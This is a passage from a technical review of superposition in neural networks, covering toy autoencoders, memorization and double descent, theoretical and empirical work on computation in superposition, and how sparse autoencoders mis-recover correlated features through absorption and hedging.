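| Features present | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
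| First and second | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a feature appears alone, this decoder recovers it exactly. When two appear together, it outputs each at half its true value. A more flexible decoder could correct this, because no other input produces the same activity. When all three appear together, no decoder can recover them, because the activity is the same as for an empty input.

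If every training example contains only one feature, the arrangement has zero loss. If the features are instead independent and each is present in 1% of inputs, about three inputs in 10,000 contain two of them and one in a million contains all three, so a dataset of 1,000 examples will probably contain neither case. Even with unlimited data, the three-feature case adds only 0.000003 to the expected squared error, whereas dropping a feature would add about 0.01. But if the three features always occur together, the arrangement loses all of them every time and does no better than a network that always outputs zero.

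Larger sets of features have far more combinations than any dataset could cover. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three features out of 1,000. If all are equally likely, a million examples cover about 0.6% of them, mostly once each. Suppose instead that the features form 100 groups of ten and that each input takes its three features from one group. Only 12,000 combinations are then possible, and a million examples contain each of them about 83 times. The other 166 million or so never occur, so they don't constrain training. Correlation therefore reduces the number of combinations a layer has to handle, but errors on the remaining ones add much more to the training loss.

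### Examples stored as features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the toy autoencoder on datasets of fixed size. The data had 10,000 independent features, each present with probability 0.001, so an example contained about ten. They scaled every example to length 1 and mostly used a layer with two dimensions so that they could plot the results.

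With small datasets, the feature directions looked disordered, but the activity vectors of the training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon, one example per corner. Henighan and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each example received, using the same kind of formula as for features. With *T* examples, the fraction was close to 2/*T*, an equal share of the two dimensions. The network was storing examples, rather than features, in superposition.

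A short calculation shows how this can work. Suppose that no two examples share a feature and that the examples lie evenly around a circle of radius *r*. Take a feature that has value *x* in one example, and give it the offset $-(r^2-1)x$. When that example is the input, the feature's reading is $r^2x - (r^2-1)x = x$, which is correct. When the input is an example at an angle θ from it, the reading before the ReLU is $r^2x\cos\theta - (r^2-1)x$. This is zero or negative for every other example as long as

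$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{1-\cos(360^\circ/T)}.$$

Any number of such examples can fit if the vectors are long enough. The minimum squared length is 1.45 for five examples, 46 for 30 and more than 50,000 for 1,000. In the trained networks, the lengths peaked at around 30 examples, probably because weight decay penalized longer vectors too heavily.

With large datasets, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. This is an extreme case because there were only two dimensions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same type of autoencoder with unlimited data and up to 10,000 features. They found that a layer represents every feature only above a critical width, which grows roughly as $k \log(d/k)$, where *d* is the total number of features and *k* is the average number active. For ten active features out of 10,000, this is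 about 70 dimensions, up to a constant factor. In narrower layers, some features had directions of similar length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though all were equally common.

Between the two extremes, the loss on new inputs rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent. Henighan and colleagues averaged results over four datasets at each size and found the same pattern in wider layers. Stronger weight decay shrank the peak and longer training enlarged it. But the loss peaked at only about 1.01, compared with 1 for always outputting zero. Even perfectly recovering five of the 10,000 features could lower it only to about 0.9995. The type of solution clearly changes, but this hardly affects how well the two-dimensional network reconstructs new inputs.

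Storing examples is closely related to merging correlated features. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, each of these features appears about once, together with nine or so others. The features are independent, but in the training data those ten always occur together, in fixed proportions, so a network can reasonably use one direction to represent the whole example. In the LessWrong thread *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a reader similarly argued that when there are fewer examples than features, treating the examples as the features explains the data equally well and more simply. A co-author of the paper replied that only the networks that stored the real features did better than chance on new inputs.

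### Replications and a correction

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the two-dimensional experiment in a comment published with the paper. He saw the same stages, but networks began to store features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and test loss between the stages peaked at 5,000 instead of 1.01. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences. In *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, Marius Hobbhahn used 1,000 features that were ten times as common as in the original experiment, and test loss peaked at a tenth of the dataset size. Hobbhahn also found double descent in a network with a ReLU hidden layer and in a model of a transformer's final layer.

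Jermyn then tested two explanations for when networks start to store features. The first was that weight decay keeps networks from storing many examples. Stronger weight decay should then have made the change happen earlier, but it did not. The second was that features must recur in different combinations before a network can distinguish them. This fits the results better. Across very different levels of sparsity, the change came once each feature had appeared about ten times, although the pattern was less clean in wider layers.

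In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan corrected their team's earlier account of medium-sized datasets. They reported that the confusing results there came from training that had failed to find the best solution. After trying many learning rates, they found that memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Above roughly 1,000 examples, the best networks grouped examples that shared features instead of storing each one separately.

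| Training examples | Average appearances per feature | Stored by the original networks | Stored at the lowest training loss found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | up to 1 | single examples | single examples |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 | unclear | clusters of examples |
| 10,000 to 500,000 | 10 to 500 | features | clusters of examples |
| Over 500,000 | over 500 | features | features |

In the third row, the original networks learned the real features even though memorizing would have fitted the training data better. The switch at ten appearances therefore reflects what ordinary training finds, while the best solution for the training data changes only at a much higher number of appearances. The peak in test loss falls largely within the range where training had failed, so it may also be partly an artefact of training.

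*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a similar mistake that its authors caught in their own work. Their network had 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough to represent every feature without superposition. Yet when each feature was absent from 99% of inputs, 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few batches of training data, so their directions take longer to separate, and a network that hasn't finished training can look like one with too few dimensions.

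*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) studied a different task, using sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network represents as it learns to add numbers modulo 53. The estimate was high while the network memorized the training sums and dropped sharply when the network began to solve new ones. One would expect this pattern if the network first stored answers one by one and then replaced them with a general method. This evidence is less direct than the polygons because a count of features doesn't show what each feature represents.

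### Repeated and unusual examples

A network can store features and individual examples at the same time. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network stored that example alongside four features, in the position a fifth feature would normally occupy. When more than five examples were repeated, it stored five of them and no features.

Jermyn estimated how many repeats are needed for memorization by comparing its benefit with that of learning a feature. Learning a feature helps on every example that contains it, or *Tp* of the *T* examples. Memorizing an example that appears *R* times helps with all of its roughly *dp* active features each time, a benefit of about *Rdp*. The model should therefore memorize an example when *R* exceeds some multiple of *T*/*d*, however sparse the features are. The results were noisy, but for larger datasets they fitted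 a threshold of about 0.4*T*/*d*.

Olah looked for memorized examples in a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, with 512 hidden neurons. Since researchers know such a network's training examples but not its features, Olah searched for the direction along which each example stood out most from the others. A few examples scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Hobbhahn replicated the measurement. Olah called the evidence "far from conclusive", because an odd digit could also stand out in a network that had not memorized it.

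### Which combinations a network has to see

More training data helps most when it contains new combinations of features. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers to recognize two properties, such as shape and colour, while leaving some combinations out of the training data. Using four times as many images of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on unseen ones. When the training data covered more than about 75% of the combinations, the network represented an image approximately as the sum of one vector for each property. These vectors were nearly at right angles, and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets.

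Uselis and colleagues also proved that if the vectors add up exactly, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. The theorem assumes that the vectors for two properties with *n* values each span 2*n* − 1 dimensions, so it doesn't cover layers with many more values than dimensions. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), networks trained in a standard way can succeed reliably on every combination only if the vectors for "red" and "square" are at right angles. The vectors for "red" and "blue" don't have to be, so values that exclude each other can overlap, just as the toy autoencoder gives opposite directions to features that never occur together.

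A model can sometimes learn a feature from fewer than ten appearances. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, proved that a linear model can learn many features from a single appearance and then handle them in new combinations. If the other features in an example are common, the model has already learned their effects, so whatever remains must come from the rare one. The linear model has no narrow layer, so the rare features never have to share dimensions, which makes learning from one example much easier than in Henighan and colleagues' network.

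### What carries over to language models

Language models train on far more text than they can memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes. One model of that size was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Morris and colleagues put at about 7 terabytes. On real text, their models memorized until they reached capacity and then began to generalize. Test loss peaked near the point where the information in the data matched that capacity. This resembles the toy result, but Morris and colleagues measured how much the weights retain and did not examine whether the models store passages in overlapping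 directions.

A model may not learn every recurring feature, even from a large amount of data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. In a simpler set-up, small networks briefly learned a rare task each time it appeared, then forgot it as they continued training on common tasks. The effect of a feature's frequency therefore depends on the size of the model and what else it has to learn.

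Some text, such as famous quotations and legal boilerplate, also recurs word for word. Henighan and colleagues suggest that memorized passages are ideal for superposition because a model recites at most one at a time. A neuron that helps recite several passages would respond to inputs that share no concept. Their toy networks show that such storage is possible, but not that language models use it.

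Even a vast dataset contains few examples of most combinations of features. One guess from the authors' side of the LessWrong thread is that many features, such as particular restaurants, are present in fewer than one in 10 million tokens. A feature at that rate would still appear 1.5 million times in 15 trillion tokens. Two independent features at that rate would be expected to appear on the same token only 0.15 times, whereas a restaurant and its street would often appear together. Training therefore gives a language model many chances to learn to separate features that belong together, but almost none for most other pairs.

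The toy thresholds of ten appearances and 500,000 examples should not hold for text, because they come from independent, equally common features compressed into two dimensions. Related features would make training examples resemble one another much sooner as the dataset grows, so a network might start grouping them with less data. It might also need more examples to separate features that rarely appear apart. Repeating the experiment of Henighan and colleagues with the word data of Prieto and colleagues, at several dataset sizes, would test both predictions.

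## Whether neurons can compute many features at once

The experiments so far mostly concern storing features. Polysemantic neurons need a further explanation, because features that share an MLP neuron also share its nonlinear step. Superposition can explain such neurons only if a layer can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, an ability researchers call computation in superposition.

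### Why storage is not enough

The toy autoencoder doesn't show whether neurons can compute many features at once, because its narrow layer is linear and its ReLUs are on the output, one for each feature. These ReLUs remove interference, and the network with 400 features and 30 dimensions used 400 of them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that reading features this way takes a layer with as many neurons as features, which a network short of neurons doesn't have.

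Elhage and colleagues tried a harder task, computing the absolute value of every input. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, doing this exactly for *d* separate inputs takes 2*d* neurons, two per input. A network with fewer neurons computed approximate absolute values when the inputs were sparse, using each neuron for several inputs.

*Toy Models of Superposition* claimed only that neurons can compute many features at once in certain limited cases, and its set-up makes the task easier. Each input arrives separately, each output has its own ReLU, and some inputs matter more than others. A transformer's MLP reads its inputs from the residual stream, where they may already overlap, and has to write its results back into the same stream, which many features share.

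### All pairs from random wiring

Hänni and colleagues studied a layer that must compute the logical AND of every pair of *d* features. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and at most *k* are present at once. The AND of features *x* and *y* is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, so a single neuron can compute it as ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1). With 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons.

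Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, including each feature with probability *r*. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has an offset of −1, so a neuron outputs zero unless at least two of its features are present. To read the AND of two features, a linear decoder averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

Take 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and *r* = 0.05. About 25 neurons connect to any given pair. If three features are present, the reading for a pair has these averages:

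| Features present | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the pair and one other | 1.05 | 1 |
| One of the pair and two others | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three others | 0.007 | 0 |

Interference stays small because a neuron gives a false output only if it happens to connect to other features that are present. When one feature of the pair is present, one of the pair's neurons gives a false output only if it also connects to another present feature, and each such connection has a probability of just 0.05. When neither is present, the neuron has to connect to two other present features. Averaging over the pair's neurons then reduces the effect of any false outputs. Each neuron in this example connects to about 50 features and helps with about 1,200 pairs, so it would look thoroughly polysemantic.

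These are averages, and a few pairs would do worse. To guarantee an error below ε for every pair and every allowed input, Hänni and colleagues set *r* to $\log^2 d/\sqrt m$, where *m* is the number of neurons, and let *m* grow as $\log^8 d/\varepsilon^2$. This grows very slowly with *d*, but it is already large for 10,000 features, where $\log^8 d$ is about 52 million with natural logarithms. There are only about 50 million pairs, so, ignoring constants, the guaranteed version saves no neurons over using one per pair.

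The theorem also assumes that *k* stays fixed as *d* grows and that each feature arrives separately. If the features arrive in superposition, the required width grows as a power of *d*: about √*d* for one layer and $d^{2/3}$ for a network with many layers, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a deep network, small errors in one layer become input errors for the next and can grow exponentially, so the construction adds an error-correction layer, which only reduces interference, after every computing layer.

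As with the storage guarantees, the features need not be independent, and correlation causes problems mainly by raising *k*. Most of the ANDs worth computing involve positively correlated features, whose co-activation rate *q* is well above $p^2$. Two rare, independent features occur together so seldom that a network that always output 0 for their AND would hardly ever be wrong.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear decoder can read the AND of any pair of features from an untrained layer, provided the layer is wide enough and has random weights and no offsets. The decoder adds the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the rest. They conclude that a model may never use a feature that researchers can read from one of its layers, and that the same doubt applies to features found by sparse autoencoders.

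Training may also produce a different circuit. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained small networks on the all-pairs task and found dense solutions, in which every neuron contributes to every output, instead of the construction's sparse wiring.

### What computing costs compared with storing

In theory, the width needed to store features grows only with the logarithm of their number. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing with features needs far more width. They considered a network that must be able to rearrange *N* features into any order, depending on its weights. There are *N*! possible orders, and weights described by *B* bits can distinguish at most $2^B$ of them. The weights therefore need at least $\log_2 N!$ bits, which grows as *N* log *N*.

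For a million features, that is about 18.5 million bits. A square matrix connecting *m* neurons to *m* others has $m^2$ weights, so at one bit per weight, holding the description takes about 4,300 neurons. By contrast, storing the million features might take a few dozen dimensions, or some other small multiple of log *N*. In general, the number of neurons must grow at least as $\sqrt{N \log N}$. The same bound holds for computing *N* chosen ANDs, and it still holds if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half.

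The bound assumes that each weight carries a constant number of bits, that the weight matrices are square and that the outputs come in a specified order. It does not depend on the activation function. Shi and colleagues stress that it concerns networks that could be set to any task in a large family, and it holds for almost all of those tasks. A highly regular task has a shorter description and could need a smaller network. Features of real data are related in many ways, so the bound may overstate what a language model needs.

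Adler and Shavit's result doesn't contradict the logarithmic width of Hänni and colleagues, who did not count the readout weights. In their construction, the ANDs stay spread over the neurons until an outside decoder reads one out. Adler and Shavit require the inputs, neurons and outputs all to fit into the narrow layer, which is closer to what an MLP between two stretches of residual stream has to do.

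Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the bound, using about √*N* log *N* neurons in a fixed number of layers and making no errors. In the simplest form, each AND has its own random set of neurons, which receives both inputs. An offset of −1 keeps these neurons inactive unless both inputs are present. Features that appear in many ANDs require two more elaborate methods. They report that later work found the simple form in small networks after ordinary training.

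The construction assumes that at most two features are present at once. Allowing *k* features multiplies the required width by a factor that grows as $k\,2^k$, ignoring logarithms, which is about 21 million for *k* = 20. The lower bound implies that *m* neurons can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ outputs, which is over a million for 4,096 neurons. The theory therefore allows hundreds of functions per neuron when very few features are active, but it is much less informative about a layer with 20 active features.

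### A confirmation that failed

Training might not find such solutions. The first apparent evidence that it does came from a network that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built for *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method that splits a network's weights into parts. The network had 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and had to output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for every one. It had only 50 neurons, alongside a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions in which each input had a fixed random direction.

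A network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the others has an average squared error of 0.083 per feature, counting only inputs where the feature is active. The trained network had a lower error, so it seemed to compute more than 50 functions. However, Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found the reason in the residual stream. The inputs' random directions overlap slightly, so each reading from the stream includes interference from the other inputs. If *E* is the matrix of the fixed directions, the stream returns $E^\top E x$ instead of *x*, and the neurons have to make up the difference. Their real target was

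$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^\top E.$$

The second term is a linear mixture of the inputs, equal to the interference from storage with its sign reversed. A network can lower its loss by cancelling some of this interference without computing any extra ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained an equivalent network in which they could choose *M*. With *M* = 0, the network no longer outperformed the simple solution on sparse inputs. The advantage returned when they used random matrices instead of the original *M*. It grew with the size of the matrix entries until their standard deviation reached about 0.03, then shrank. The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues of *M*, as expected if the mixture determined the solution.

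Bhagat and colleagues tested whether mixing had merely helped training reach a good solution that would also work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it with *M* = 0, and its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution. They did not work out the whole mechanism, and weights they built by hand from *M* beat the simple solution but did not match the trained network. Their "probably" seems appropriate for the mechanism, but the evidence that the advantage came from the mixing is strong.

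The comparison with 0.083 was also unfair once *M* was present, because that figure applies to a target without mixing. The original result was therefore weak evidence for shared computation even before anyone knew how the network worked.

### What happened under another loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixture and changed the loss. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so this was largely researchers correcting their own result. The network again had 50 neurons and 100 independent inputs, each active with probability 0.02, and had to output ReLU(*x*) for every input. It had no residual stream or offsets.

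When trained on squared error, the network learned half of the 100 functions almost perfectly and ignored the rest, but when trained on the average fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8. Ignoring half the functions gave a fourth-power loss about 28 times as high as that of the network trained on that loss.

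The exponent matters because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. An error of 1 on one output has the same sum of squares as errors of 0.2 on 25 outputs, but the fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The fourth-power loss therefore penalizes widespread weak interference much less than the large error from dropping a feature.

The weights are much stronger evidence of real sharing than the loss alone. Each input strongly activates a set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, with weights around 0.34. Its weights to the other neurons are slightly negative, around −0.02. Every neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords, so all 50 are polysemantic. Two random codewords of this length would share about 0.6 neurons on average. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the best linear way to undo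 them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the codewords by taking the values that one input produced on its codeword and placing them on another input's codeword of the same length. In every case, the largest output was the one for the second codeword. So the set of active neurons identifies the function, and the neurons' exact values matter little.

Three numbers describe most of the solution: one weight inside the codewords, one weight outside them, and a scale for the output. A network built from these numbers and the trained codewords had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The ratio was 1.12 with artificial codewords of five neurons each, arranged to overlap as little as possible, and 1.90 with random codewords that were not arranged this way. The details of the code hardly matter as long as the load is even and the overlaps are small.

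Sharing neurons makes the network less accurate here. It consistently outputs less than the true ReLU, because a smaller output also leaks less into the functions of inactive inputs. It also computes only two functions per neuron, far fewer than the hundreds that are possible in theory.

The dependence on the loss is harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues got shared neurons with squared error, but their network had a ReLU on every output to remove small false readings, and the network in this experiment doesn't. Adding output ReLUs would show whether that explains the difference. Language models are trained on the negative log-probability of the next token, not a squared or fourth-power error, so neither result transfers directly. The inputs were also independent, so the experiment did not test the expectation that, when inputs are correlated, features that occur together get codewords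 with little overlap.

### The case against sharing in MLPs

These results show that neurons can share computation, and that training sometimes makes them do so. Linsefors, who has also worked on toy models of computation in superposition, doubts that neurons in transformer MLPs share computation this way. Her essay of 27 November 2026 limits this claim to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. The essay had received no comments in its first days online.

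Her first reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. The constructions partly support her. Without correction, errors can grow exponentially with depth, and even the small fourth-power network has to weaken its outputs to limit leakage. But Hänni et al. and Adler and Shavit both show that deep networks can control the noise when few features are active. The strength of her objection therefore depends on how many features a real MLP handles at once, which is an assumption in the theorems.

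Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do. The architecture supports this, since a transformer with 32 blocks, each with an MLP four times as wide as the stream, has 128 neurons for every dimension of the stream. This explains why superposition should appear in the stream first. It doesn't show that the MLPs have enough neurons, because a language model might have uses for many more functions than its neurons could compute separately.

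The third reason is that error correction probably uses more capacity than it adds. In the deep construction, it takes up every second layer, which is a lot for a model with only a few dozen. Ignoring logarithms, this lets a layer of width *m* handle about $m^{1.5}$ features, or 64 per neuron at a width of 4,096. The logarithmic factors could wipe out that gain, and we can't tell from an asymptotic theorem whether they do. Evidence from models would be more useful. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which language models appeared to correct small disturbances along particular features. If that holds up, models do use some of their capacity for correction, though it could serve the residual stream alone.

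Only Linsefors's last reason rests on a measurement of a language model. VPD, a method from Goodfire that splits a model's weights into subcomponents, finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons computed many more functions than their number, one would expect more subcomponents. But VPD might merge functions that share neurons or miss the rare ones. The fourth-power network would be a good test of this, because it has 50 neurons and computes 100 known functions. If VPD found about 100 subcomponents there, a low count in a language model would be much more convincing, but if it found 50, a low count would be almost no evidence. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network to test methods of this kind.

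### More facts than neurons

An obvious objection to Linsefors, which she raises herself, is that language models know more facts than they have neurons. If each fact needed a neuron, some neurons would have to serve more than one fact.

*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an MLP can store many more facts than it has neurons. A fact here is a link from a key, such as "France", to a value, such as "Paris". The MLP has random input weights, and a formula sets its output weights without any training. It stores *F* facts in about *F* log *F* parameters, which is the best possible rate, and a transformer block can use it to recall them. An MLP with 16,384 neurons and a stream of 4,096 dimensions has about 200 million parameters. Ignoring constants, it could store nearly nine million facts, or more than 500 per neuron.

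This construction avoids much of the noise that worries Linsefors. The MLP looks up one key at a time, and it succeeds if the correct value scores higher than every other value, however much interference remains. Storing facts in shared neurons is therefore easier than computing the ANDs, where many outputs have to be accurate at once. But the construction shows what an MLP could do with random neurons, and trained neurons may work differently.

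Facts could also outnumber neurons without any neuron representing unrelated concepts. A fact could depend on a combination of neurons that each have one broad meaning, and there are about eight trillion ways to choose five neurons out of 1,000. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. The number of facts is therefore evidence of superposition only if each fact is a feature with its own direction, rather than a combination of features that the neurons already represent.

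## Recovering correlated features from a network's activations

Nobody has a list of a trained network's features, so researchers must estimate both the features and their directions from the layer's activity. This is harder than compressed sensing, where the directions are known in advance. Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool, but they have particular difficulty recovering features that occur together.

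### The sparse autoencoder's loss

The numbers that a sparse autoencoder computes from the activity *h* are called latents. With one learned direction $u_j$ per latent $z_j$, the latents and the rebuilt activity are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j z_j u_j .$$

Here σ is a ReLU or something similar, and *b* and *c* are offsets. The set of directions $u_j$ is the dictionary. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, write the general loss as

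$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the standard version, *S* is the sum of the latents' absolute values, so λ controls how strongly the loss penalizes using latents. Other versions drop this penalty and keep only the largest latents for each input or batch. The last term, which some versions omit, prevents latents from becoming permanently inactive.

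The training loss does not measure whether a dictionary matches the network's features. Training therefore finds the true feature directions only if no other dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well with fewer active latents or smaller latent values. When features are correlated, such a dictionary often exists.

### Animals and dogs

Suppose a layer stores "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular unit vectors *a* and *g*, and each feature has value 1 when present. Every dog is an animal, so the layer's activation is *a* + *g* for dogs, *a* for other animals, and zero for everything else.

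A dictionary with the true directions needs two latents for a dog. A merged dictionary replaces *g* with *a* + *g*, and its animal latent reads along *a* − *g*, which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly, but the merged one uses fewer latents:

| Input | Probability | Cost with true directions | Cost with merged direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
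| Other animal | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prove the general case in *A is for Absorption* (2024). If the child feature is present with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent appears without it with probability $p_{10}$, merging lowers the sparsity penalty from $2p_{11} + p_{10}$ to $p_{11} + p_{10}$. Their merged direction has length 1.41. If all directions must have length 1, the merged latent must equal 1.41 instead, and the average penalty in the example is 0.27, still below 0.30.

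In feature absorption, the dog latent also includes the animal direction, and the animal latent fails to activate on dogs. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the animal latent would not notice the problem.

The proof also shows that the activity alone cannot identify the directions. For any δ between 0 and 1, a dictionary with directions *a* and *g* + δ*a* rebuilds every input exactly if the animal latent reads along *a* − δ*g*. More data of the same kind would not help determine δ, and the sparsity penalty is always lowest at δ = 1. The problem is partly one of definition, because "dog" could be something the network adds on top of "animal" or something it writes in place of "animal", and the activity would be the same. Deciding between the two requires finding out whether later layers read the animal direction when the input is a dog.

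Chanin and colleagues ran this kind of test on a language model, using spelling. One latent was active on words that start with S, but not on "short", which had its own latent. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect once they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent. The model was therefore still using the general direction for "short", although the general latent was inactive. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested.

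In toy tests, four features had orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions, and an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them when they were independent. When one feature (the child) could appear only with another (the parent), the autoencoder merged those two but still recovered the other two perfectly, which isolates the dependence as the cause. The problem persisted when the child appeared with its parent only 95% of the time. The parent's latent then had a value of 1.00 when the parent appeared alone but 0.67 when both were present.

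An autoencoder with extra latents can split a general latent such as "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry", which does little harm if the researcher notices. It can also learn a latent for a combination, such as "red triangle", in addition to those for "red" and "triangle". This saves one active latent each time the two features occur together, which happens with probability *q*. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, *q* is 0.0001 when they are independent and can approach 0.01 when they are correlated. Correlation can therefore increase the average saving by up to a factor of 100.

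### Too few latents

Absorption occurs when both features have a latent. An autoencoder with fewer latents than there are features makes a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging. They trained single-latent autoencoders on two features at right angles. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs, and they varied how the second depended on it.

| Relation | Chance of second feature if first is present | If first is absent | What the latent learned |
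|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | first feature only |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | a mixture under a weak sparsity penalty, first only under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | first, minus some of the second |

The reconstruction error explains the mixing. Take the hierarchical case and ignore offsets and the penalty. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second feature completely, for an average error of 0.05. Tilting the direction by an angle θ changes the error to

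$$0.30 - 0.20\cos^2\theta - 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 ,$$

which is lowest, at 0.038, when tan θ is 0.24. This is close to the quarter that the trained autoencoder learned. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here, because the second feature never appears alone and so adding it to the latent never activates the latent on additional inputs.

The calculation is essentially PCA. A network with too few dimensions merges correlated features for the same reason an autoencoder does, as Elhage and colleagues' toy models did, so we can't tell from a merged latent whether the network or the autoencoder merged the features. For example, a "Christmas" latent might have a component along the "December" direction. In Chanin's tests, that component would have to be the autoencoder's error, because the true directions were orthogonal. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks themselves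 give related words overlapping directions, so in such a network that component could be correct.

With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both features perfectly even though they were correlated. In the positively correlated case, the second feature accompanied the first one 40% of the time, compared with 95% in the absorption test. Moderate correlation therefore did not impair recovery in these small tests as long as there were enough latents.

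In practice, no width avoids both errors, because widening an autoencoder reduces hedging but increases absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments on language models, hedging fell with width but was still present at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried.

### Too few active latents

Researchers also choose L0, the average number of latents active per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that a low L0 produces wrong directions. Before that, researchers had mostly treated the choice as a matter of taste, trading sparsity against accuracy.

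The smallest test had five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each present in 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. One feature was correlated with the other four. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder recovered every feature. When L0 was lowered to 1.8, training started from the correct dictionary but moved away from it. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the feature they were correlated with, or a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative.

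A larger test used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average. With L0 at 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one with the true directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The true dictionary does worse because it has to leave out about six of the features in a typical input, whereas mixed latents can partly include features that usually occur with the ones they represent. Comparing the two by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, the usual method, would therefore lead to rejecting the correct one. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct.

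Both tests had more dimensions than features, so neither involved superposition. Even with this geometry, the easiest possible, correlated features and a poor setting were enough to make an autoencoder fail.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which the dictionary's directions overlap least on average, because directions that mix the same features overlap. This gave the correct L0 in the toy tests. In language models the minimum was sometimes broad, but overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and the latents also worked best as classifiers at about that L0. Many published autoencoders use an L0 below 100. The method assumes that the true feature directions are close to orthogonal. If a network represents related features with overlapping directions, minimising overlap could favour the wrong L0.

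### When recovery is guaranteed

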